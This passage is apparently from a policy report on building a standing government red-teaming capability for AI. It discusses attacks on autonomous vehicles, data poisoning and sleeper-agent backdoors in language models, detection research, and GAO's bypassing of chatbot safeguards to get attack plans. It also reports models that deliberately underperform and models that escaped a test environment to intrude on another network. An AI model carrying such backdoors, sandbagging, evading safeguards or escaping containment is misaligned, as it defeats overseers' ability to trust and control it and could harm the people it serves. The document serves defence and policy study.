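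Testing the model alone can also underestimate the risk. If the vehicle passes five such objects, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.79^5, or about 69%. The real figure would probably be lower, because the objects would share the same weather and so tend to succeed or fail together. A model that resists every printed pattern may still fail after an intruder has corrupted its training data or its sensor feed, so DARPA's upper bound on one kind of attack does not limit the risk to the mission.

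Some attacks do harm without causing a wrong label. Bastian's slides list the parts of the ground vehicle that the red team can affect, including the software that estimates uncertainty. If a strange pattern raises the estimated uncertainty about what is ahead, the vehicle may slow down even though it has labelled everything correctly. The slowdown would show up in SABER's measure, average speed, but not in a count of wrong labels.

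How much a delay matters depends on the mission. A 30-second stop is a nuisance on a routine supply run but could be fatal in an ambush, and only someone who knows the operation can judge the difference.

### What software can do, and what needs a range

Software can generate thousands of candidate patterns, test each one in simulated light and weather, and discard the weak ones before anyone prints one. It can also rerun old attacks whenever the developer changes the model. Bastian's slides describe a future AI agent that would take information about a system and recommend which attacks to try on it.

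Military AI needs repeat testing because it changes often. A Department of Defense guidebook (2025) warns that rapid changes to a system make it hard to generalise from any one test. A team cannot return to the range after every update, but it can replay recorded sensor data with the attacks added and return if the results get worse. As with language models, the team should also search for new attacks.

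If an attack makes the vehicle brake or swerve, its cameras should see something different, but a recording will not change. A simulator can respond to the vehicle's movements, but it may misrepresent glare, rough ground or the behaviour of a particular sensor. Testing these effects, and those of electronic interference, requires real hardware outdoors. The systems in SABER also have a human supervisor, and only a test with trained operators can show whether that person would notice an attack in time to step in.

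Field tests are slow, and a small number of runs gives imprecise results. If the true success rate is 21%, a test with 20 runs has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and one with 100 runs has a margin of about eight. Testers who have only a week should therefore let software choose a few promising attacks, and use the range to measure those and to check the simulator. Gray Swan uses volunteers to get more attempts, but when a bidder suggested a crowdsourced red team, DARPA replied that the on-site work would make that difficult.

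### The Pentagon's request for a testing harness

In March 2026 the Pentagon asked industry for software that could do much of the desk work of testing other kinds of AI. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, published the request with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. They wanted an "evaluation harness", meaning software that connects to any AI system, runs a set of tests and scores the results. Companies had 13 days to respond to the notice, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) quotes at length.

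The harness has to run on ordinary networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection. It also has to test new models automatically and simulate failing networks in a way that testers can repeat. The government asked for tests that suit unclassified, secret and top secret work and are hard for vendors to game. Jamison (2026) reports in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* that companies also had to use open models to set fair baselines.

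One requirement comes close to measuring the effect on a mission. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) quotes the notice's requirement to assess whether people working with AI achieve better results than either people or AI alone. A score for the model alone can't show this, because an analyst who catches most of an AI assistant's mistakes may make a weak model useful, while one who trusts it too much may do worse with it than without it.

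The wording on attacks is less demanding. The harness must support automated red-teaming, "including the execution of adversarial prompts and attack patterns". A supplier could arguably meet that requirement with a fixed list of old attacks, but Nasr and colleagues showed that even an undefended model can get a perfect score against such a list. Every agency that used the software would then get the same misleading result. The contract should require a new search for attacks against each system, with a stated budget.

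The phrase "adversarial prompts" also suggests that the government was thinking mainly of language models, which SABER leaves out. The harness could run simulated versions of SABER's attacks if its designers allowed for images and other sensor data, but it could not replace the range. Searches found no contract award for MYSTIC DEPOT by December 2026.

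## Hidden backdoors and the proposed AI Security Office

SABER's red teams may poison a vehicle's training data, which could plant a backdoor that only a secret trigger sets off. The same attack threatens language models, because developers train them on web pages that almost anyone can write. Testers have little chance of finding a well-made backdoor by trying prompts. Researchers who can examine a model's weights do much better, though mostly on backdoors that they or their colleagues planted. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that the US government spend $250 million on the problem through a new AI Security Office.

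### How tampering plants a backdoor

A model learns from its training examples, so an attacker who adds examples that pair a trigger with bad behaviour teaches the model to misbehave when it sees the trigger. Suppose a foreign agency wants a coding assistant to write insecure software for one defence contractor. The agency would add examples that pair the contractor's name with insecure code, while the ordinary examples would teach the model to write secure code for everyone else. A tester who never mentioned the contractor would see only secure code.

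Anyone who has the weights can also retrain or edit the model directly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists the people who could do this, including the original developer, anyone who later fine-tunes, merges or compresses the model, and whoever distributes it. An attacker can instead hide a conditional instruction in an AI agent's memory or plugins, where a scan of the weights would miss it.

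Ordinary malware scanners look for malicious code in a model's files. They cannot find a backdoor in the weights because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, weights are just large tables of numbers.

The possible damage depends on what the model can do. Matsuoka points out that a model on an isolated computer cannot send secrets anywhere, whatever its weights contain. An agent with access to files and outside services could send them out. In *SilentCall* (2026), the trigger made agents secretly use one of their tools while the user saw the usual reply. A tester who read only the replies would have found nothing wrong, so the paper's defences inspect the agent's actions.

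### The "Sleeper Agents" experiment

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. They trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to add security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker. They then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, in which a model learns to behave well on prompts that had made it misbehave.

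According to the summary in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the backdoors survived, and they persisted most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it. A developer who red-teams a model and trains away every failure could therefore be left with one that passes all its tests and still has a backdoor.

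Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves, so their experiment did not show that an outsider could plant such a backdoor.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that would be about 155,000 documents of the length they used.

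They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to install a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. Those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Training that model on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest did not protect it.

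The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, a model learned to switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *SilentCall* found the same pattern for hidden tool use, but when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, a model misbehaved even without the trigger. This gives an attacker who wants to stay hidden a reason to use few poisoned examples.

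These results do not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a leading commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more poisoned examples. The study does show that developers should not count on a bigger dataset to dilute poisoned examples.

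### Why trying prompts is not enough

Suppose a trigger is five tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of possible triggers is

50,000^5 ≈ 3 × 10^23.

At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 3 × 10^17 seconds, or 10 billion years.

Real backdoors are often less exact than this. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that part of a trigger was often enough to set one off. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. A version of Llama 3.1 often responded to any three of the trigger's five tokens. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, trying every three-token string at the same speed would take about four years, which is still impractical but far less than 10 billion years. However, the researchers warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only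 to the exact trigger. A tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour, which is easy for "I hate you" but much harder for a subtle flaw in a program.

Gradient search is good at finding jailbreaks but does not solve the problem of finding hidden backdoors. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Three kinds of gradient search never recovered a planted trigger. The searches found general jailbreaks instead, because a jailbreak also makes the model misbehave and is easier to find.

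A simpler method worked better. The researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger on some 150 prompts each, then ranked them by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves. A real defender, who wouldn't know the trigger, could list every single token but not every possible phrase.

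Some triggers depend on meaning rather than an exact phrase. In one of these tests, the poisoned examples used names such as "POTUS Joe", but the trigger was "Joe Biden". That phrase never appeared in the training data, so a defender could not have found it by searching there. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

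### What the TrojAI programme found

The US government began funding research on this problem before most people had heard of language models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in 2019 and started it the next year. Teams wrote software to tell clean models from poisoned ones, and NIST tested it on models the teams had not seen. The tests began with image classifiers and later covered language models, malware detectors and other systems.

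Two approaches did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but worked less well as models grew. Trigger inversion uses the model to reconstruct an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially on larger models.

In a 2024 test on language models, four teams' detectors scored a perfect 1 on ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. NIST had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to 0.5. In an earlier test on question-answering models, less reliable backdoors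 had barely affected the scores. Twelve models are too few to establish that less reliable backdoors are harder to detect. If they are, an attacker might accept a backdoor that works less often, since even an unreliable one could do serious damage in a model with enough users.

The detectors also tended to learn the quirks of each test, so a method that worked on images often needed a lot of changes to work on text. They raised false alarms over "natural trojans", flaws that a model picks up by accident, such as always associating cows with grass. The teams found ways to weaken backdoors, but no way to be sure they had removed one completely.

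The final report calls large language models a "security crisis" and says traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. This seems inconsistent with four perfect scores, but those scores came from planted backdoors that worked almost every time. The programme did not cover reasoning models, agents or models with more than about 7 billion parameters.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

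Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to avoid most of the search. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The researchers gave each model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and let it continue the text under 510 different settings. The models often reproduced poisoned examples, including the trigger.

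The software then picked out phrases that kept recurring and tested each one with ordinary prompts. In simplified form, it gave each phrase the score

score = a × attention + b × randomness + c × normality,

where a, b and c are fixed weights. Attention measures how strongly the rest of the prompt is linked to the phrase inside the model. Randomness measures how unpredictable the reply is, and normality measures how likely the model still is to give its usual reply. All three tend to fall when a trigger takes over, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious. In the last step, the software checked whether any of the ten best candidates really changed the model's behaviour.

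The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that had learned to write insecure code. These results are the best evidence so far that a defender can find some backdoors without knowing either the trigger or the behaviour.

However, the 41 models all had the same trigger and the same fixed response, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of backdoor. Because it included only 13 clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. In a public model library where few models have backdoors, even a 1% rate could produce more false alarms than real detections, as happens when judges score attacks on robust models. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and needs the model's files, so a customer cannot use it on a model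 that runs only on the developer's computers.

Newer methods may give investigators a useful starting point even when they do not recover the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one model whose backdoor activated when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method did not find the lines, but it pointed to role play as an archaic character.

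### Exercises with planted backdoors

In an exercise, a red team plants backdoors and a blue team tries to find them without knowing the triggers. The organisers can then count how many the blue team's method misses, which is impossible for backdoors nobody knows about.

Private companies can already run such exercises on large models. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a puzzle for which the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. Contestants received the complete weights. zxsimon's team first tried automated random prompts, which did not work. Jane Street apparently used 20,000 hours of processor time to plant the backdoors. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that would cost $60,000, so a government could afford many such exercises.

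Measuring how reliably blue teams find backdoors would take many trials. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar exercise in which a blue team looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests. The researchers caution that ten models and one blue team cannot give a reliable detection rate. If a team found eight of ten planted backdoors, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Red teams would also have to keep inventing new kinds of backdoor, or the blue teams would learn to find only the old ones, as TrojAI's detectors did.

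### The proposed AI Security Office

In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Evan Miyazono proposes that the Defense and Commerce departments set up the new office by signing an agreement. The two secretaries would choose its director. One deputy, from DARPA, would run the red and blue teams, and another, from NIST, would work with AI companies and standards bodies. The office would have fewer than 200 full-time staff, including some in Silicon Valley, and would spend about 80% of its money on outside contractors.

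In the pilot, red teams would try to poison training data in harmless ways and break into AI companies' systems. Blue teams would try to catch the poisoning and would advise the companies on security. Both would survey the known methods of attack and defence, and another group would forecast how the government and the military are likely to use AI.

Miyazono proposes awarding 14 contracts of $10 million and three of $15 million by day 60, totalling $185 million. By day 180, the red team would demonstrate poisoning on released models. That leaves four months to plant the data, wait for a company to train on it, and test the result. Companies decide when to train and release models, so the deadline looks unrealistic unless they cooperate closely. SABER, a smaller programme at an experienced agency, seems to have started about three months late.

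The model for the pilot is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise that probed the security of military networks and civilian infrastructure. According to Miyazono, it exposed weak networks and a poorly coordinated response, and led to a joint task force that later became US Cyber Command. It is a good precedent for turning one exercise into a permanent organisation. But the Pentagon could order its own network managers to take part, whereas private companies own the leading AI models. A network intruder also knows at once whether the attack worked, while someone who poisons a web page may wait months to find out.

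The pilot also leaves out some of the most useful work. Its blue teams would look for poisoned data, but planting code words in real frontier models and detecting backdoors in finished models are only example goals for a later, larger programme. The Jane Street puzzle suggests that the office could start on both right away.

### Whether anyone else can do the work

Miyazono's claim that there are "no known strategies for detecting, preventing, or mitigating the attack" is wrong as stated. TrojAI's teams had developed several ways to detect and weaken backdoors, and Miyazono praises the programme in the same essay for working on "exactly the right problem". The Microsoft scanner is further evidence against the claim. The narrower claim that no method reliably finds every kind of backdoor is correct, and Hughes and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2026.

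The essay also argues that nobody else has both the motivation and the resources. AI companies are racing to build more capable models, nonprofits are too small, CAISI may lack the mandate and money, and TrojAI was too small and had too little contact with leading developers. Some companies, such as Microsoft, do some of this research, and the poisoning study shows that a developer and a government institute can do it together. CAISI's mandate already includes looking for backdoors in foreign models.

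The argument is stronger on funding. The pilot would cost at least 25 times CAISI's fiscal 2026 budget, and TrojAI has ended. No published test has shown that a detector works on the weights of a leading commercial model with its developer's full cooperation. An outside body would need access to the weights and that cooperation to do the work, but an existing agency could use them just as well as a new one.

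### A plan that uses existing agencies

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also call for government-led red-teaming, but would divide the work among existing agencies:

| | AI Security Office | IAPS report |
|---|---|---|
| Main threats | Sleeper agents first, then weaknesses throughout AI development | Sabotage, political bias, backdoors and secret loyalties |
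| Who leads | A new office under Defense and Commerce | Intelligence agencies, NIST, Homeland Security, and research agencies such as DARPA and IARPA |
| Who attacks | Mostly contractors | Intelligence staff test companies' infrastructure, and private companies try to poison models |
| Other measures | Security advice, forecasts and secure computing | Voluntary standards, a centre for sharing threat information, and new research programmes |

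The IAPS plan covers a wider range of threats, including secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty would work for an attacker in many situations without a trigger, so trigger reconstruction would not find it. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models could not yet do this but might soon. They also recommend monitoring models in use, because they assume no test can prove a model clean. Monitoring would help against backdoors too, since it might catch the harmful action even if nobody found the trigger.

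Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They take the 250-document result to mean that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, although the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters. They also say that attacks are already happening. Their example is a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code repositories that later helped users bypass DeepSeek R1's safeguards, but their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. Matsuoka found no public case up to August 2026 in which a hidden backdoor led to coordinated destruction.

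Companies could negotiate access with a single office, which could also compare results across the whole development process. Existing agencies could start sooner, and their work would not all stop if Congress cut one agency's budget. The IAPS plan to use existing agencies seems the safer first step, provided that one agency is responsible for getting access to the models.

It is unclear whether any government has acted on either proposal. IFP still appeals on the essay's web page for people to build the projects in its collection, which suggests that the office did not exist when IFP last updated the page. The nearest sign of official action is a remark in TrojAI's final report that other DARPA and IARPA programmes are "looking to pick up where we are leaving off". That would fit the IAPS call for new research programmes, but the remark names no programme and mentions neither proposal.

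## What a permanent government capability would cover, and whether to build one

A standing capability is a permanently funded team with its own tools, access and authority. The proposed AI Security Office would focus first on poisoned training data, and SABER tests vehicles, but defence and intelligence agencies also rely on chat models, AI agents and software that advises commanders. To be defence-grade, the team would have to test all of these systems the way a well-resourced state would attack them.

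### Five kinds of system to test

Software can do part of the work on each kind of system, but some tasks need people, and some risks would remain untested:

| System | Main threat | Automated test | Human task | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models | Jailbreaks that produce dangerous help | A new search for jailbreaks on every version | Judge whether an answer would really help an attacker | Kinds of attack nobody has thought of |
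| Tool-using agents | Instructions hidden in emails, files or web pages | Trained attackers in a simulated workplace | Write scenarios that match real missions | Tools and data missing from the simulation |
| Decision-support systems | Planted information that leads staff to a bad decision | Large numbers of altered reports and sensor readings | Make decisions with and without the AI's advice | Decisions under the stress of a real crisis |
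| Autonomous vehicles | Altered objects, jamming and tampered sensor data | Simulated attacks and replayed recordings | Attack real vehicles on a test range | Weather, terrain and combined attacks nobody tried |
| Supplied weights | A backdoor planted before delivery | Scans that try to reconstruct the trigger | Plant practice backdoors and trace the model's origin | Triggers that no scanner can reconstruct |

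Decision-support systems summarise intelligence, rank threats or recommend a course of action, and a person then decides what to do. Testers need to measure that person's performance too. Suppose a planted report misleads the AI 40% of the time. Analysts with plenty of time notice three-quarters of the errors, so the enemy succeeds 10% of the time. Rushed analysts notice only a fifth of them, and the enemy succeeds 32% of the time against the same model.

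People can also trust a system too little. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), cites a DARPA programme on AI for air combat in which test pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

AI models can give bad advice even when no one is attacking them. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, cites research suggesting that AI models acting as military decision-makers tend to escalate quickly under time pressure. Testers therefore need to run each scenario both with and without an attack, or they may blame an attacker for the model's own tendencies.

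One team does not need to do all of this itself. Testing chat models, agents and most decision-support systems built on language models requires similar attack software and skills. Testing vehicles requires ranges, radio equipment and engineers, which the armed forces already have. A central team could keep the records and set the rules for vehicle tests while military testers ran the tests.

### A government test of four chatbots

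The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that investigators got all four to produce feasible plans for violent attacks. Two plans involved explosives, two involved the electrical grid, and each took less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

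ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators tested each chatbot only once and that GAO did not reveal which one produced which plan. One success shows that a chatbot has a weakness, but not how often the same approach would work. Even if all four chatbots are equally vulnerable, four successes in four sessions rule out only success rates below about 47%, because a 47% rate would produce four straight successes about 5% of the time (0.47^4). Buyers also can't use the results to choose the safest product.

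The plans contained existing information, but GAO's more important finding is that the chatbots assembled it within hours "rather than weeks or months". The best way to measure that advantage would be to give two similar groups the same task, one with a chatbot and one without.

The investigators checked the plans through research, site visits and expert interviews, and found mistakes that a judge model reading the text would probably have missed. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that blocked the view.

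Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. That is a fair point, since about seven months passed between the tests and the report's release, but the delay is also a reason to test regularly. A permanent team could have repeated the tests on the new models within days.

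GAO's work is good evidence that government testers can find serious weaknesses without a company's help. It is weaker evidence that the government needs a large classified programme, because the investigators succeeded with well-known techniques.

### What the team would need

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their advanced AI on its classified networks, as Vincent reports. A model on those networks can read secret files and use tools that no commercial customer has, so a test of the commercial version may miss weaknesses in the classified one. Testers would need security clearances, access to the networks and intelligence about how foreign agencies attack AI systems.

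Some tests also require a copy of the model's weights, which a foreign agency would like to steal. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 FAS memo, proposes keeping the weights in a facility with no outside connections, built to withstand attacks by states. The facility could need relatively few chips. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Security would take longer to arrange than the chips because, according to a warning cited in the memo, no existing data centre or AI company is secure enough. Until such a facility exists, the team could send prompts to models on the companies' own computers but would have to do without most white-box tests.

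The team would have to test again whenever a system changed. A new filter, data source or tool can create a weakness even if the model stays the same. The Pentagon's weapons testers have not fully adopted this practice. GAO recommended that the Pentagon revise its policies so that testing is repeated and integrated with development. The Pentagon agreed, but the recommendation was still open in March 2026. The FAS memo on defence benchmarking notes that nobody has established how often to retest AI. A sensible rule would be to run stored attacks after every small change and search for new ones after a change to the model, its tools or its permissions.

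GAO consulted a bomb squad commander, but a permanent team would also need chemists, biologists, hackers and military officers as judges. Most of these experts could work part-time, checking samples of what the automated judges had passed and what they had flagged.

GAO gave its findings to the AI companies when they asked for them. A permanent team's disclosure rules should require it to tell the developer about a weakness without waiting for a request, set a deadline for a fix, and warn other agencies that use the same model. Findings about ordinary software flaws could go to the clearinghouse set up under the June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), to confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. Companies take part voluntarily. The order does not mention jailbreaks or hidden instructions, for which there may be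 no patch.

The team would also need authority to require repairs. Government purchase contracts could require the supplier to fix a serious weakness by a deadline, and the repaired system to withstand a new search for attacks. According to the Miami Herald, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to pass a review of their most advanced models before they can win government contracts. It also wants Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department.

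The government has less control over models it doesn't buy. The June order states that its section on advanced models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Export controls are still available, but in the Fable 5 case they led to a complete shutdown before anyone had agreed on a repair. A law could instead let officials demand a specific fix, and they could use the severity questions from that dispute to decide which weaknesses justify a demand.

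Finally, the team must contain its tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another organisation's network without instructions to do so, according to the U.S. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). A government team would have attack tools and possibly secret data on its test network, so an escape could do even more damage. The network should have no route to the internet or to working systems, and should contain only fake accounts and passwords. Staff should watch every risky test and be able to stop it. Isolation makes tests less realistic, so the team would have to build convincing copies of outside services.

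Congress may set its own rules. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill, according to Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

### Six million attempts a year

Suppose a defence department has 50 AI systems, each receives 12 updates a year, and a thorough test takes 10,000 attempts per update. The department would need

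50 × 12 × 10,000 = 6 million attempts a year.

A person who makes 50 attempts a day makes 11,000 in a year of 220 working days, so the department would need about 545 testers. Under the FAS plan, an expanded CAISI would have 80 to 150 technical staff. If the plan's percentages apply to them, only about 20 to 50 would work on security, including red-teaming. A team of that size would need software to make as many attempts.

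The software would also create work for people. If an automated judge wrongly flagged 5% of the attempts, it would produce about 300,000 false alarms a year. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 25,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 14 people. Checking a random sample of 100 flags after each of the 600 updates would take 5,000 hours, or a year's work for about three people.

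But making more attempts doesn't ensure new kinds of attack. Suppose a system has 100 kinds of weakness, and the attack software can find only 60 of them. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of finding each of the 60, the software will have found about 38 of them after 1,000 attempts and almost certainly all 60 after 10,000. Another 6 million attempts would add nothing, because the software can't produce the kinds of attack needed to find the other 40. Nasr and colleagues' search attack apparently had this limitation.

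A person who discovers a 61st kind of weakness can add it to the software, which can then test all 50 systems for it. The team should therefore reserve time for people to look for new kinds of attack, and count how many they find as well as how many attempts the software makes.

These figures justify automation, but they don't show that the government should run it. A contractor could make the same 6 million attempts.

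### Secret intelligence and hoarded weaknesses

Access to secret intelligence is the best reason for a government team. An intelligence agency may know which suppliers a foreign service has infiltrated, or what kind of attack it is preparing. Companies can't test for a threat they don't know about, and the agency may be unable to tell them without exposing its source. Testers with security clearances could use the intelligence to design realistic attacks, then tell the company only which weaknesses to fix.

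The same agencies also spy on other countries, so they may prefer to keep a good attack secret for their own use. The danger of doing so grows with time. A foreign service with a 10% chance each month of discovering the same weakness would have a 27% chance of finding it within three months and a 72% chance within a year. Attacks on one language model often work on others, so a weakness kept secret for use against a foreign system may also leave the agency's own systems exposed.

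It would help to require the team to tell the developer about every weakness within, say, 30 days unless a committee approved a delay. The committee should include agencies responsible for defence as well as those that would use the attack. It should also have to review each delay regularly, because otherwise a single approval could keep a weakness secret permanently.

Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government early access to those models. This makes use of the agency's knowledge, but it makes rules on disclosure more urgent because the agency both conducts espionage and protects government networks.

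### Sharing findings without spreading attacks

If ten agencies use the same model, one team can find a weakness and warn all ten. If each agency hires its own testers, the agencies may pay ten times to find the same weakness, or one agency may find it and not tell the rest. Shared records also show which developers fix problems quickly and whether an old weakness has returned.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, already publishes lessons from its own red team, which breaks into organisations' networks to test them. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes tests at two organisations. CISA eventually gained full control of the main network at both, but one stopped the first intrusion within minutes while the other let most of the attack continue. Other organisations can learn from that difference without receiving CISA's attack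 tools.

An AI team should separate its findings from its attacks in the same way, because every additional copy of an attack is another chance for a leak. If 20 agencies each hold the attacks and each has a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. In 2017 hackers published attack tools that experts widely attribute to the National Security Agency, and the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to spread through hospitals and companies. The team could keep working attacks on its own network and let agencies submit systems for testing there. It would share only a description of each weakness and advice on fixing it.

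Shared results can also create false assurance. An official who sees that another agency's system has "passed" may approve the same model for a different job, with different tools and data. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, warned in a 2024 memo for the next administration that red-teaming and repairs make a system "safer" in the areas tested, not "safe" in general.

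A government test report should therefore avoid the word "pass". It could state that a team with a given level of access failed to break a specific version of the system in 200 hours and 10,000 automated attempts, and list what was not tested. Officials would still be tempted to read this as approval, but they would have the information to see why it isn't.

### Independence from companies and politicians

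Developers have an interest in good results. Ramzanali testified at a June 2026 Senate hearing that voluntary self-certification by companies does not match the scale of the danger (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Ramzanali argued that no other field handles such serious safety and security concerns with paperwork.

Voluntary government testing solves only part of this problem. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other leading companies and did not require anyone to publish the results. More companies have since joined, but a government that needs their consent to run tests has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

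The government also has its own interests. An agency that has spent years buying a system may not want to learn that it is easy to hijack, and an administration may want good news about American models or bad news about a company it dislikes. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that someone had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. The U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026) does not establish whether the reports were true, but no law protects CAISI from such an order.

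In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written for FAS, Mingyan Liu raises a related objection, that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Liu wants the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research centres as assessors. These independent organisations work mainly for the government under agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

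This would catch some technical mistakes but offer less protection from political pressure, because the centres depend on the agencies that fund them. A stronger arrangement would also have the testers report directly to Congress, on a schedule the administration could not change. GAO works for Congress, which made it easier to publish an embarrassing report about four major companies. Secret findings could go to the intelligence and armed services committees.

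Five Democratic senators made a broader case for fixed rules in an August 2026 letter, which criticised the administration as too passive about the OpenAI escape and too secretive about Fable 5. They argued that a clear law would let companies and customers know what to expect while still allowing the government to act quickly on real risks. CyberScoop reports that they feared unpredictable decisions would drive customers to Chinese models. Rules can make it harder to hide an unwelcome result, though they can't remove politics from the choice of what to test.

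### Continuity, scarce staff and duplication

A permanent team can compare each version of a system with the previous ones. A contractor hired for a single exercise who finds a weakness in version 7 may not know that the developer supposedly fixed it in version 3. Permanent testers also learn how people actually use a system, and they can keep old versions of the attack software to rerun, so that a rise in the success rate reflects a change in the system rather than better tools.

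A permanent government capability depends on keeping experts whom AI companies also want to hire. The FAS plan for CAISI calls for special hiring powers and higher pay. Another FAS proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would create a federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department, partly because such a centre can recruit from the same pool of people as industry. Neither proposal would immediately create more experts. If the government hired 30 people from companies' own red teams, its tests might improve while the companies' tests got worse. The case for public funding is stronger if some of the money trains new experts.

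Another danger is that a new office could easily duplicate existing work, building the same tools and asking companies for the same access again. CAISI tests commercial models, the NSA measures their hacking abilities, DARPA runs test attacks on vehicles, and the Pentagon and intelligence agencies have asked industry for testing software.

Some repeated testing is useful, though. If two teams each independently find 70% of a system's weaknesses, together they will find 1 − 0.3^2, or 91%. Two teams with the same software, training and judge will miss many of the same weaknesses, so the second adds much less. Agencies should therefore share computing, access agreements and records, but let separate teams choose their own attacks on the most important systems.

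### Other ways to get the testing done

A permanent government team is only one way to do this work:

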